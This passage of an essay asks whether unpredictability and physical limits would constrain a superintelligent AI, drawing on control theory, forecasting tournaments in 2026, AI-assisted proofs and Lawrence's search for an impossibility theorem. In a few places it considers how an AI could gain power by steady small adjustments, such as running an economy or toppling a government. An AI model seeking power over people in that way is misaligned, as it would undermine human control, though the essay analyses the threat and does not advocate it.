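The right-hand side is the formula for the prediction horizon. So if an agent can measure and adjust a system, the horizon limits how long the agent can leave the system alone, but doesn't limit how long it can stay in control. AI Impacts makes the same point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust the seeding every day.

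Control also has limits. The pond has only one number to measure, while the atmosphere has far too many for anyone to measure and adjust them all. Small nudges work only near states that the system would reach and briefly hold on its own. Holding the pond at a density of 0.6, which is not such a state, would mean removing 36% of its capacity every week. In politics or business, other people are also trying to influence the outcome, often in the opposite direction. Control theory therefore doesn't show that an AI could run an economy or topple a government, only that we can't rely on unpredictability to stop one.

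### When long-range forecasts matter

In 2021, the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen found that short-range forecasts can matter much more than long-range ones to someone who can adjust as conditions change, even when the distant future is very uncertain and adjusting is costly.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the ideal size of a factory changes from year to year. Each year its owner loses the square of the gap between its actual and ideal size, plus *a* times the square of any change in its size that year. The larger *a* is, the more it costs to change course. If the owner counts all years equally, the best plan gives each forecast *m* times as much weight as the forecast for the year before, where

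*a* = *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)²

The table compares the weight of each forecast with the weight of this year's ideal size.

| Cost of changing course, *a* | One year ahead | Five years ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 75% | 24% | 6% |
| 90 | 90% | 59% | 35% |

Forecasts ten years ahead matter only when changing course is very hard, and they matter most when a decision can't be undone. An AI that could revise its plans quickly and easily would therefore lose little by being unable to predict far ahead. But the decision to build a superintelligent AI may be irreversible. If so, the limits on prediction would be a bigger problem for the people deciding whether to build it than for the AI.

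### AI forecasters in 2026

AI's forecasting record offers some evidence about how far forecasting can improve beyond human ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best language model it had tested had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

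Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. A contest in which people and AI answer the same questions at the same time avoids this problem.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

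| Round | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in the latest round was far too small to distinguish from chance, and the top four individual forecasters were still human. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions.

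Nobody has shown that AI forecasts far better than the best people, however. On some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price, and that 442 had done worse than if they had simply copied it. This could mean that market prices are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, or that AI had only recently become good enough to compete. The first explanation will look much more likely if AI forecasters improve for several more years and their scores level off near those of the best people.

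These contests also provide little evidence about forecasts with long lead times. The events in Metaculus's spring round were at most a few months away, and today's AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have scored their ten-year forecasts. Alexander adds that researchers still need to learn how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Lawrence's first step requires conditional forecasts, because an agent choosing between options has to predict what would happen under each.

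### Progress that needs no forecast

AI can make progress in mathematics without predicting a chaotic world, because a proof doesn't depend on tomorrow's weather or on how voters behave. A computer can also check each step of a proof, so a mathematician can correct a mistake before building on it.

AI had produced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations by September 2026. In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof after working with the company's AI model Claude. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, cites AI's success in mathematics as one reason he no longer believes that language models are poorly suited to forecasting.

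Mathematics has limits too, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. But this is a limit on search, and AI has already overcome many obstacles that stopped people. In much of software and parts of engineering, as in mathematics, someone can test a result soon after producing it. So an AI could be far better than people in these fields even if its ten-year political forecasts were no better than ours. It would still have to deal with people and events to turn its discoveries into power, but it could do much of that one short step at a time.

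### The search for an impossibility theorem

Lawrence has since looked for a stronger result, a law that would rule out extreme intelligence as physics rules out perpetual motion. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), he compares AI companies promising superintelligence to carmakers in 1925 promising a car that needs no fuel. He clarifies in a footnote that, strictly speaking, he means a "superintelligence singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself without limit, a much narrower idea than AI that is better than people.

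Lawrence starts from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. In the slides for his March talk, *Information, Energy and Intelligence* (Lawrence, 2026), he says that superintelligence violates this and other physical limits, including limits on memory and on how fast anything can learn from data.

These limits rule out an AI that learns infinitely fast or computes without using energy, but not one far more capable than a person. According to figures from the same talk, Landauer's principle requires only about 100 joules a year for 10¹⁵ operations a second, a low estimate for the human brain. The brain uses about 600 million joules a year. Even at 10¹⁸ operations a second, a high estimate, that is about 6,000 times the minimum. A real computer unavoidably uses energy in other ways, which Lawrence lists,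 but Landauer's principle alone would allow far more computation than the brain does with the same energy.

To look for a more general law, Lawrence invented what he calls the inaccessible game, a mathematical system that no outside observer can get information from. *The Inaccessible Game* (2025) requires the sum of the separate variables' uncertainties to stay constant. Two fair coins, for example, have one bit of uncertainty each, or two in total. If they always land the same way up, the pair has only one bit of uncertainty, and the other bit is information that the coins share. If they are independent, the pair has two bits of uncertainty and the coins share no information. The game moves from correlated states towards independent ones.

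*The Origin of the Inaccessible Game* (2026) replaces this ordinary measure of uncertainty with its quantum version, because the ordinary one doesn't allow the starting state that Lawrence wants. In *The No Barber Principle*, Lawrence (2026) looks for rules that never need anything outside the game to settle a contradiction. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's paradox of a barber who shaves all the villagers who don't shave themselves, and only those. If he shaves himself, he shouldn't, and if he doesn't, he should. Lawrence suggests avoiding such contradictions by choosing a mathematical framework in which information can't be freely copied. He calls the paper's arguments "informal, but suggestive".

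None of this is yet a theorem about intelligence. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (January 2026), Lawrence asks whether an impossibility theorem would follow from a proof that the laws, data or computation Laplace's demon needs are irreducible. He says he doesn't know, calls his ideas "only suggestive" and expects to have made errors. In October, he was still asking, in his *Information and Intelligence* slides (Lawrence, 2026), whether superintelligence and perpetual motion are impossible for the same reason.

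Even if Lawrence found such a theorem, it might not apply to the AI that Bostrom worried about. The theorem would show that no intellect can predict everything perfectly, as Laplace's demon does, but a superintelligent AI would only have to be much better than people.
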